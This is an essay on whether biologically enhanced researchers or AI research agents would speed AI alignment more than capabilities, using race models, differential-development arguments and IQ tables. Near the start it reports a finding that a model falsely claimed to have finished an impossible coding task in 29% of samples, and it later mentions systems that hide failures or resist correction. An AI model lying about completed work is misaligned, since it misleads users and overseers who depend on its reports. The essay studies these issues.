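# Would enhanced researchers or AI assistance speed up alignment more than capabilities?

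## What are the two routes, and what do they speed up?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more powerful, cheaper or more general. Many alignment researchers fear that capabilities research will produce a system far more capable than any human before anyone knows how to make it safe. People have proposed two ways to increase research ability to prevent this. The first is to make some people much more intelligent by biological means, in the hope that they solve the problem. The second is to have AI systems do the research, or a growing part of it.

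Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to complete an impossible programming task, and the assistant says it has finished. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied in this way in 29% of samples. Finding out why the assistant lied, and training it to admit failure, is alignment research. Getting it to solve problems that last year's version couldn't solve, or to solve them at half the price, is capabilities research.

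Some techniques advance both alignment and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly for safety reasons, because it could train a system toward a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. It made the model better at doing what users asked, which was the alignment aim, but also made it a far more useful product, whose success helped set off a commercial race in capabilities.

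In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual alignment research, which people judge mainly by argument because no experiment or score yet settles whether it is right. For example, measuring how often a model lies is empirical, while deciding how much can be inferred from that measurement about a much more capable successor is largely conceptual. Help that suits empirical work may do little for conceptual work.

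### Raising human intelligence

Enhanced researchers are researchers whose intelligence has been raised by biological means. Much of the writing on the subject comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes online as tsvibt and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he describes "strong" enhancement as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so these gains are two standard deviations or a little over three.

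He uses IQ because it is easy to measure, but grants that it captures only part of what he cares about, which includes judgement, creativity and philosophical ability. His definition does not include kindness or conscientiousness.

Benson-Tilsen's 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets an even higher goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. He estimates that one person in a trillion reaches that level, so we wouldn't expect even one by chance among the eight billion people now alive. A gain of 50 points would take an average person less than halfway there, so the goal needs either a much larger gain or a very high starting point.

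Embryo selection is the one method already on sale. A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually yields several embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA and adds up thousands of tiny genetic influences into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and nobody alters any DNA. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as sellers of polygenic selection. Nucleus was offering to predict intelligence, among other traits, when CBS News covered the company in December in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

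The gains from embryo selection are modest. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that, by Nucleus's own whitepaper, choosing the best embryo over an average one is worth about 7 IQ points in a batch of ten and about 5 in a batch of five. The 14 points Nucleus advertises is the expected gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch of ten. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* had estimated gains of about 3 and 2.5 points, respectively. The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had failed to show it could pick out the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers polygenic screening unproven and currently unfit for clinical use. Even a 7-point gain is less than a quarter of the 30 points at which enhancement starts to count as strong.

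Germline editing changes DNA at the very start of life, so the child carries the change and can pass it on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States and that the companies in the field are at the laboratory stage. One of them, Origin Genomics, tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations, and its chief executive says her only interest is healthy children. The firms are also fragile. Manhattan Genomics, which Origin's chief executive had earlier co-founded, shut down in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

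Correcting one faulty gene is a much smaller task than strong enhancement, which would require combining many variants that each have a very small effect. Benson-Tilsen estimates what strong enhancement could achieve from existing polygenic scores, which explain over 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and trait is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should then produce a person about 3.3 standard deviations above average in IQ, or 50 points. The calculation assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. It also assumes that the score reflects genetic causes, but Live Science notes that many effects in existing scores reflect the regions and social circumstances that genetically similar people share.

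Laboratories could build such a genome by editing stem cells at many sites or by iterated meiotic selection. In the second method, they would put cells in a dish through repeated rounds of the division that makes eggs and sperm, keeping the best-scoring cells each time. Either way, they would then have to give the cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical settings that determine which genes are active in an embryo. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck and says that nobody fully understands how to do it. The children would also need about twenty years to grow up.

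Adult methods would avoid that wait, but he considers them speculative in his overview. He gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic ceiling for editing the brain cells of living adults, because many genes have their effect before adulthood and many cells would not be edited. Another method would connect distant parts of the brain with electrodes. He guesses that a major effect would take over a million connections, but implants at the time of writing provided fewer than ten thousand and killed more neurons than they recorded. A third method would transplant lab-grown neurons, but good ones are hard to grow. Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in the parents' route, and *New cause area* (2026) argues for more resources for "reprogenetics", his term for biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children.

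### Having AI systems do the research

AI research labour means research tasks that AI systems carry out, with or without human direction. At the modest end, a scientist chooses the question, designs the experiment and has a coding assistant write the software. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe two further stages. In the first, AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own toward a goal) build tests, run experiments and try to improve a model's score on a measure of alignment, while people set the targets and interpret the results. In the second, the agents would propose whole research programmes and assemble much of the case that the next model is safe, and human researchers would review the agents' reports much as a funding body reviews reports from its grantees.

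An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments. Narrow versions exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, each given one fault to fix in another model, such as deception or flattery. The agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip, checks the score on public safety tests, and tries again. Across ten such faults, the agents' best methods brought significant improvement and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

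People already knew how to measure these faults, and a method that succeeds on a measured task may not work in other settings. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, which The Decoder covered in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, AI agents far outscored two human researchers on small models, but the agents' best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic applied it to a production model.

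### Who argues for which

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, makes the best-known case for enhancement. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that alignment is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers. It stresses how hard it is for researchers to know whether they understand a problem. Alchemists, for example, believed they were close to making gold and had no reliable way to tell that feeling from real understanding. Most sciences can learn from such mistakes, but MIRI expects the first serious mistake with a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to leave no chance to recover. It hopes that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would catch their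 own errors in advance. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so nobody would have to instil human motives in them from scratch.

MIRI wants frontier AI development to stop first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against the AI industry. It also acknowledges that it has no expertise in the biology and that the plan may not work.

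Benson-Tilsen shares much of this outlook and says he favours enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does. His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) adds a more general argument that hardly anyone thinks making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it probably helps. He does not claim this as a proof, and the argument leaves open that extra intelligence could increase the danger up to some point and reduce it only beyond that.

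Support for AI labour comes largely from the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. When Anthropic presented the ten-fault study in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), it argued that as AI begins to build itself, automation becomes more important for safety research to keep pace. Carlsmith argues at greater length that if AI systems do large amounts of capabilities research at high speed, while alignment still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He proposes to aim first for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. That should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and the resulting AI workforce could then take on that problem.

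MIRI replies that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers must already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Carlsmith only needs AI that can do a very large amount of work at the level of today's best human researchers, and he expects any system capable of escaping human control to be capable of that. So the two sides differ mainly on whether that work would be enough. Carlsmith accepts that it might not be. In that case, he writes, the remaining choices are never to build superintelligence or to turn to enhanced human labour, which he broadly supports but worries would take too long.

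### Why either route could speed up the wrong research

Both enhancement and AI assistance add ability that could be used for capabilities research as well as alignment. Using a polygenic score to raise a child's intelligence doesn't determine what the child will work on. Benson-Tilsen reports that several people have asked him whether enhancement would simply supply more talented capabilities researchers, and he calls the objection valid. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he starts by assuming that enhancement would speed up all research. He also assumes that it would be open to everyone, because he thinks that reserving it for people of good character is largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

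An automated researcher is just as general. The agents that Chen and colleagues built read papers, devise a training method, run it and keep what raises the score on safety tests. If those tests were replaced with a test of programming skill, much the same loop would be capabilities research. It may even work better for capabilities because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want, while alignment researchers have to rely on proxies. Whoever runs the agents chooses the test, and for the strongest models that means companies that make their money from capabilities. Enhanced people would choose their own work, but in a labour market where those same companies are recruiting.

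## When does a general speed-up favour alignment?

If enhancement and AI labour both raise research ability in general, their effect on alignment depends on which fields they speed up most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this way of thinking "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could die out or permanently ruin its future. He assumed that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and in what order. So he recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons.

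Bostrom treated an advance as neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it. He also put intelligence augmentation and superintelligence on his list of technologies to promote, because both could help against many threats at once and he thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. He conceded in a footnote that enhancement would also make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions.

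Bostrom argued that superintelligence would speed up defences against destructive nanotechnology. Two decades later, Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, called the passage remarkable and suspected that few people would still count work on superintelligence as protective. He points out that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

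Nielsen also doubts that people can sort new technologies into protective and dangerous ones. One of his examples is brain-computer interfaces, a speculative route to adult enhancement. Some people have told him that these are obviously protective because they would put humans on a more equal footing with AI. Others consider them obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to influence or even dominate their users. Nielsen wants independent people with different outlooks to regularly re-evaluate any such label.

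He is more confident about why safety tends to fall behind without deliberate help. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because the danger was obvious and fell on paying customers. Markets handle a risk much worse when it is distant, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product, and the risk from a future superintelligence is all three.

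People who agree on what counts as protective can still disagree about a general speed-up, because they use different tests and the same speed-up can pass one and fail another. They may ask whether it helps alignment proportionally more than capabilities, whether researchers will finish alignment before someone builds dangerous AI, or whether enough years will remain for work that can't be sped up.

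### Finishing before dangerous AI

Suppose that alignment needs A more years of research at today's pace, and that dangerous AI is C years away. Some new source of research ability then multiplies the pace of alignment by a and the pace of capabilities by c. Researchers will finish alignment in A/a years, and someone will build dangerous AI in C/c years. Alignment comes first only if

a/c > A/C

The left side is the differential effect, or how much the change speeds up alignment compared with capabilities. The right side measures how far behind alignment starts.

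Suppose A = 30 and C = 10, which are numbers invented to illustrate the model, not forecasts. Alignment must then speed up more than three times as much as capabilities. Suppose also that governments are negotiating a treaty to restrict dangerous AI, and that the negotiations take eight years however fast research goes.

| Change in pace | Years to finish alignment | Years to dangerous AI | First to arrive | Treaty in time? |
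|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | Dangerous AI | Yes |
| Both double | 15 | 5 | Dangerous AI | No |
| Alignment doubles | 15 | 10 | Dangerous AI | Yes |
| Alignment ×4, capabilities ×2 | 7.5 | 5 | Dangerous AI | No |
| Alignment ×7, capabilities ×2 | 4.3 | 5 | Alignment | No, but alignment is ready |

Doubling the speed of both alignment and capabilities research doesn't change which finishes first, but it makes the treaty too late. The differential effect alone doesn't determine the outcome. It equals two if alignment research doubles in speed while capabilities research continues at its old pace, and also if alignment research quadruples in speed while capabilities research doubles, but the treaty arrives in time only in the first case.

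*HIA and X-risk part 2* raises both problems in a list of objections to enhancement that Benson-Tilsen wants to test but doesn't fully endorse. If alignment is already losing the race with capabilities, speeding both up equally makes it lose sooner. Regulation depends on policymakers and the public understanding the danger and negotiating a response. Most people now alive would get little or no enhancement, so they wouldn't do this any faster.

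The same invented numbers also give a reason to speed everything up. When both paces double, the gap between dangerous AI and finished alignment shrinks from 20 years to 10. If humanity had a 95% chance of surviving each year of that gap, it would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 years and a 60% chance of surviving 10. *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* applies this reasoning to technology in general. With faster development, someone could design a synthetic pandemic sooner, but the means of managing one would also arrive sooner, so the dangerous period between them would be shorter.

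Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the argument most rigorously in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assign each level of technology a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at that level. To get cumulative risk, they multiply each level's hazard rate by the time society spends there and add up the results. Moving faster reduces the time spent at every dangerous level, and so lowers the total, provided that technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total to be finite. If it never does, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Stopping permanently at a level with any constant risk also guarantees eventual catastrophe.

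They add that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety, so risk can rise at first and then fall as technology advances. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

That conclusion requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a case where it fails. Technology becomes more hazardous as it advances, and its progress speeds up while protective policies still improve on a fixed calendar. If the acceleration is large enough, cumulative risk goes from finite to infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. The eight-year treaty has the same problem on a smaller scale.

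The case for a general speed-up also depends on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from creating it. If each risky experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster and policy stays the same, running the same experiments earlier doesn't change the total risk. MIRI's view of superintelligence is close to this case, because MIRI expects the first serious mistake to be fatal. If that is right, nobody would live through the gap between dangerous AI and finished alignment, so shortening it would save no one. The argument for general acceleration is much stronger if society could live with imperfectly aligned AI for some years and repair the damage along the way.

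### Improving the ratio

Both routes add research labour, so their differential effect depends partly on where that labour goes. Suppose N_A people now work on alignment and N_C on capabilities, that each field's pace is proportional to its number of researchers, and that a newcomer is as useful as an existing researcher in either field. The alignment share, s, is the fraction of the added labour that goes to alignment. Alignment then grows more than capabilities in proportion if

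s > N_A/(N_A + N_C)

In other words, a larger fraction of the newcomers than of existing researchers must choose alignment.

With 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, again as an illustration, the break-even share is 1,000/51,000, or about 2%. If 1,000 newcomers arrive and 10% of them go into alignment, alignment grows by 100 people, or 10%, while capabilities grows by 900, or 1.8%. The ratio moves in alignment's favour even though nine in ten newcomers went into capabilities.

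This low threshold is encouraging for both routes, but winning the race requires a much larger effect. The differential effect in this example is 1.10/1.018, or about 1.08, while the race with A = 30 and C = 10 requires more than 3. At a 10% alignment share, reaching 3 would take more than 43,000 newcomers. About 39,000 of them would work on capabilities, shortening the time to dangerous AI from ten years to 5.6. If the alignment share were below about 5.7%, no number of newcomers would be enough.

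Newcomers may also be more useful in one field than in the other. Let u_A be what one newcomer adds to alignment, measured in existing alignment researchers, and let u_C be the equivalent for capabilities. The condition becomes

s > u_C·N_A/(u_C·N_A + u_A·N_C)

If newcomers are twice as useful in capabilities as in alignment, the break-even share rises from 2% to 3.8%, and if they are ten times as useful, it rises to 17%. If they are twice as useful in alignment as in capabilities, it falls to 1%.

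Finally, building the tools or doing the alignment work may itself advance capabilities. This is spillover. Let S be the number of extra capabilities researchers who would have the same effect, and let L be the number of newcomers. Alignment gains more in proportion only if

s·u_A·L/N_A > ((1 − s)·u_C·L + S)/N_C

In the example with 1,000 equally useful newcomers and a 10% alignment share, the two sides are equal when S reaches 4,100, which is about four times the number of newcomers. Spillover would reach that level if it made each of the 50,000 existing capabilities researchers 8.2% more productive. A small improvement in something that the whole capabilities field uses can therefore cancel a large proportional gain in a small field.

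The model simplifies heavily. Twice as many people rarely produce twice as much research, and both fields also need computing power. The model also treats all years of alignment work as interchangeable.

### Preserving serial time

Serial work is research whose steps must be done in order, so adding people does not shorten it. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), MIRI's Nate Soares uses this idea to argue against a common defence among AI researchers that although their work advances capabilities, it advances alignment more and so does good overall. He thinks most research defended this way does more harm than good.

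Soares explains why with a toy model, in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human-level abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that people can do in parallel, so in principle 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. Different people can work on these at once, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

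If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the serial chunks of alignment work, which need 25 years. A project that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought AGI two years closer would guarantee failure, because AGI would arrive after 24 years. Yet the project would look very good by the usual accounting, since it would complete 90% of the alignment work and remove less than 8% of the remaining time. Soares thinks people who claim two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress are usually making this trade, in which they speed up parallel work but lose time needed for serial work.

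As a rule of thumb, he regards work close to observing how current systems behave as more parallel, because many researchers can make observations at once, even of a single artificial mind. He thinks work that requires new concepts is more serial. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas. A new generation then learns the technical tools while still young enough to see the problem differently, and replaces those ideas. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts they could fit into five years, however many talented people joined once AGI was close, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

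Soares is open to some research that might advance capabilities. He is more favourable to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what minds and optimisation are, although he thinks it will probably fail and could also advance capabilities. He believes its progress is much more serial than that of most alignment work, and that its researchers are less likely to publish results that speed up the industry. So he mainly objects to spending serial time on progress that more people could have made later.

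Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky had applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He expected safe AI to depend more on mathematics and insight than unsafe AI, which people could cobble together from many pieces. Unsafe AI would therefore gain more from extra people and computing power, and slower growth would give work on safe AI more time. He didn't propose slowing the economy deliberately, since he thought any one person's effect would be tiny. One reader replied that if everything slows equally, safe and unsafe AI still arrive in the same order. This holds in the simple race model but fails if some of the work takes a fixed number of years.

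*Economic growth and parallelization of work* makes a more basic objection. A more productive researcher can do in one career what would otherwise take several people, without a newcomer having to learn the subject from scratch. For that researcher, higher productivity is like having more time, so it should help serial work, whereas adding people does not.

On Soares's numbers, AGI is 26 years away and alignment needs 25 years of serial work. Suppose a change doubles the pace of capabilities, so that AGI arrives in 13 years. If alignment only gains more people, its serial work still takes 25 years and it fails. If every researcher also completes each serial step twice as fast, the work takes 12.5 years and alignment just succeeds. This requires every step to speed up, which can't happen if the field is waiting for a new generation to grow up.

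Enhancing researchers and using AI assistance could both help with serial work if they improve individual researchers. An enhanced researcher might need fewer years to follow a difficult chain of ideas. Extra copies of an AI system would help little with such a chain, but a faster or more perceptive system might finish it sooner. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that AI systems could rapidly grow in number and also improve in "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Limits on how far research can be divided up could also slow automated capabilities research, or even prevent it from taking off.

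A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* asked Soares for a similar model of capabilities research. If building AGI also contains long serial chunks, then work on its parallel parts wouldn't bring it much closer, and the trade he condemns would do less harm. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks few such chunks remain. Without some such difference between alignment and capabilities, his argument is much weaker.

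Other readers questioned how serial alignment is. One pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering progress speeds up greatly in wartime. Another replied that many engineers could help once someone had worked out how to approach alignment, but that nobody had yet. A third suggested that researchers might never need a complete theory in advance. They could align current systems well enough to get help aligning slightly stronger ones, and repeat this as long as their methods stayed ahead of each new generation of AI. This would replace one long serial wait with many shorter steps, and is close to Carlsmith's hope for AI labour.

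More capable systems can also make some alignment research possible. According to one commenter, people can't interpret the patterns learned by small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those learned by deeper networks trained on a large collection of images. Waiting for better systems may therefore save serial work in some areas, but it also uses up time. Enhancement also takes time. A commenter who thought highly enhanced adults could exist within 30 years remarked that adding more people doesn't shorten a pregnancy.

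Another reader objected to estimating the net effect of research at all, because most of the ways a piece of research could help alignment haven't happened yet, so a person can reach almost any conclusion. Researchers also want to believe that their own work does good, and it would be suspiciously convenient if their estimates always supported that belief. The objection applies to Soares's preferred research as much as to the work he criticises, and it strengthens Nielsen's case for independent evaluation.

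Anyone comparing enhancement with AI labour still has to estimate three quantities for each. The first is usefulness, meaning how much the new labour adds to alignment and to capabilities, including whether it shortens serial work or only adds more workers. The second is the share of the labour that goes to alignment, which depends on who controls the labour or, for enhanced people, on what they choose to do. The third is spillover, which could speed up capabilities before the new labour has done any alignment research.

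## Would smarter researchers help alignment more than capabilities?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether more intelligent people would be better prepared for a machine superintelligence. He began by imagining a device that speeds up everything equally. It would change no outcome, because the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. Enhancement can therefore make a difference only by speeding up some processes more than others.

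He then compared a short period of preparation by more intelligent people with a longer one by people like those alive today. Which is better depends on the problem. Suppose people can foresee a new weapon that will give every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. Countries would have to learn to avoid war, and they might learn this mainly through long experience. If greater intelligence doesn't speed up that learning much, enhancement only makes the weapon arrive sooner. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is different because nobody can get direct experience of it until it is too late, so people have to rely on foresight and theory.

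In that case, he argues, two things matter when superintelligence arrives: how much progress researchers have made on controlling it, and how well people can apply that progress and improvise whatever is missing. Enhancement clearly makes people better at improvising. Its effect on research progress looks neutral at first, because if faster thinking is the only reason superintelligence comes sooner, people still do the same thinking before it arrives.

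Bostrom expects smarter researchers to help alignment more than capabilities. Researchers building AI can make up for a lack of insight with trial and error, but he sees little room for that in the control problem. Because "time can substitute for wit" less in the control problem, extra intelligence is worth more there. In an interview that Afflictor reposted as *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, he compared progress at present levels of intelligence to a billion monkeys hammering at typewriters until something usable appears. He hoped that smarter people would rely more on insight and so foresee more hazards.

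Alignment research has changed since Bostrom wrote his book. For example, the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built work by ordinary trial and error. Bostrom's argument now fits conceptual alignment research much better than it fits experimental work.

Benson-Tilsen's description of capabilities research has an important exception, which he calls "Blue" research in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. This is the blue-sky search for new kinds of AI, as opposed to large training runs that use proven ideas. Blue research depends on difficult ideas, so he guesses that enhancement would speed it up more than most other research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows how much a single idea can advance capabilities. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017. Their largest model trained in three and a half days on eight chips and beat earlier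 systems on a standard translation test. An enhanced researcher with the insight to advance alignment might also find the next transformer, and would know within days whether it worked.

### Narrow targets and single attempts

Even if both fields need difficult ideas, alignment could gain more from smarter researchers because they have fewer chances to correct a bad idea. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes take more understanding to reach because they are a small part of what could happen. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where and how to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, it is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to get usable energy from it. He expects that building an AI that wreaks havoc also takes less knowledge than building one that benefits humanity.

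He adds that AI developers can learn from repeated failures, as long as none of them kills everyone. People trying to align the first AI capable of killing everyone may get only one attempt. Because they can't rely on trial and error, they need theory and foresight, which require more brainpower.

The narrow-target argument shows that alignment is harder than building an unsafe AI, but not that smarter researchers would help alignment more than capabilities. A problem may be so hard that another 30 IQ points make no difference. Powerful AI is also a narrow target, because almost every possible computer program does nothing useful, but developers reach it by improving systems step by step and measuring the results.

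So the argument depends mostly on the claim that alignment allows only one attempt. If methods that work on today's systems keep working on slightly stronger ones, researchers will get many attempts, and foresight will matter less. If the worst failures appear only in systems that can hide them or resist correction, researchers will learn much less from practice on weaker systems about how to get that one attempt right.

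### Recognising a real solution

MIRI's argument for enhancement is about judgement more than speed. The If Anyone Builds It website argues that for people at today's level of intelligence, thinking they have solved alignment is only weakly related to having solved it. Like the alchemists, modern scientists can cling to favourite theories until the evidence forces them to stop, and some don't stop even then. MIRI blames this on a lack of care and self-awareness, and thinks enhancement could remedy it.

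Judgement could matter more than speed in alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that one alignment proposal in a hundred would work, and that researchers accept nine in ten of the proposals that would work and one in ten of those that wouldn't. Only about one in twelve of the proposals they accept would work. If they had ideas ten times as fast but judged them no better, that fraction would stay the same. To raise it to nine in ten, they would have to accept only about one in a thousand of the proposals that wouldn't work. Capabilities researchers can make progress with much worse judgement, because accepting a bad idea usually leads only to a failed experiment.

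MIRI cites Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a few hints, long before anyone could see the clocks on satellites drift as the theory predicts. But in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version of the theory with the wrong equations, and Einstein defended it for about two years. He gave it up partly because it explained less than half of a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The equations he found in November 1915 explained all of it.

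Einstein therefore needed far less evidence than most scientists, but he still needed some. MIRI's hope for people a step or two beyond him is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed such a person.

If MIRI is right, a comparison of speeds leaves out the main benefit of enhancement. In the race model, A is the number of years alignment needs at today's pace. If today's researchers can't solve the problem, A is infinite, and working faster won't help. Enhancement would have to take researchers past the threshold at which they could solve it. Anything weaker would speed up capabilities and leave alignment unsolved.

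### Why alignment might gain less

Benson-Tilsen also makes a detailed case against his own side in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. It begins with the lack of feedback in alignment research, which Bostrom saw as a reason for enhancement. Capabilities researchers can always find something to work on by looking at what current systems do badly. They can try many ideas, see which work and refine systems that partly work. The most important alignment problems, by contrast, appear mostly in AGI that doesn't exist yet. Researchers lack the concepts to think about such a system and often don't know what questions to ask.

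Capabilities researchers can also use more of what other fields discover than alignment researchers can. Faster computers, better algorithms and ideas from neuroscience are more likely to help someone build a mind of any kind than a safe one. Enhancement would speed up those fields too.

Benson-Tilsen next argues that capabilities ideas combine more easily than alignment ideas. A new training method may work with many model designs and datasets, so one discovery leads to many experiments. An alignment idea is often a better understanding of why some type of solution must fail. This saves researchers wasted effort but gives them fewer new things to try.

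It also makes the work harder to divide. Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to the P versus NP problem in computer science, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods can't settle it, and newcomers who don't know these results will probably waste their time on one of those methods. He thinks alignment researchers likewise have to learn most of the known obstacles before they can choose a promising direction, so extra people duplicate more of each other's work. He isn't sure the comparison holds, because mathematicians may not have needed one of those results to find the next.

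Bostrom's argument and Benson-Tilsen's counter-case share the premise that capabilities research has more feedback, but lead to opposite conclusions about which field enhanced researchers would help more. Feedback gives an enhanced researcher more to work with, but it also lets less gifted people make progress, which makes extra intelligence less necessary. A small increase in ability may help capabilities more, while an increase large enough to let someone make progress without experiments may help alignment more.

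Finally, Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment depends more on traits that are only weakly correlated with IQ. Researchers need the patience to stay with a problem, the humility to look for flaws in their own ideas and the sanity to keep thinking clearly when no experiment can correct them. They also need what he calls a security mindset, and the discipline to drop interesting work that won't solve the problem. If these traits don't improve, they limit how much a higher IQ can help.

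A formula from computing called Amdahl's law describes such limits. Let f be the fraction of a field's work that goes faster when researchers are more intelligent, and let k be how many times faster that part goes. The field as a whole then speeds up by

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

The table uses invented values of f and assumes that enhancement makes the affected work in both fields four times as fast.

| Assumption | f in alignment | f in capabilities | Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Differential effect |
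|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities waits for experiments | 80% | 40% | 2.5 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Alignment also waits for patience and wisdom | 50% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.43 | 1.12 |
| Capabilities needs new ideas as much as alignment does | 80% | 80% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Capabilities needs new ideas, and alignment waits for wisdom | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.64 |

The first row is closest to Bostrom's view and the last to Benson-Tilsen's counter-case. Even in the first row, the differential effect can't go above 3 however large k becomes, and the race with A = 30 and C = 10 requires more than 3. On these numbers, faster thinking alone won't be enough if alignment starts that far behind. Enhanced researchers would have to find a shorter way to a solution, or one that today's researchers would never find.

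### Somewhat smart and extremely smart people

Benson-Tilsen concludes from his counter-case that alignment gains most from a larger number of extremely smart people, while a larger number of somewhat smart people helps capabilities without giving alignment any relative advantage. This would count against modest methods such as embryo selection. However, raising everyone's intelligence a little also produces more people at the extreme. This would happen if every child in a generation gained the 7 IQ points that Nucleus claims for a batch of ten embryos, assuming IQ followed a normal distribution with an unchanged spread.

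| IQ above | People per million, average IQ 100 | People per million, average IQ 107 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22,800 | 62,600 | 2.8 times |
| 145 | 1,350 | 5,650 | 4.2 times |
| 160 | 32 | 205 | 6.5 times |

The generation would have almost 40,000 more people per million with IQs above 130 and only about 170 more above 160, but the group above 160 would grow much more in proportion. If capabilities research needed people above 130 and alignment needed people above 160, the growth factor for the pool of potential alignment researchers would be about 2.4 times that for capabilities. So even modest enhancement could favour alignment, provided that it can produce people at the level alignment requires. If alignment needs people well beyond Einstein, a 7-point gain would supply almost none of them, and capabilities would get nearly all the benefit.

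The argument also requires that greater ability keeps improving results, even at the top of the range. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed thousands of people who did exceptionally well at about age 13 on tests meant for university applicants. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues compared people within the top 1% in mathematics. Those in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents and published more scientific papers than those in the lowest quarter. The team also followed 320 people whose scores put them in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans.

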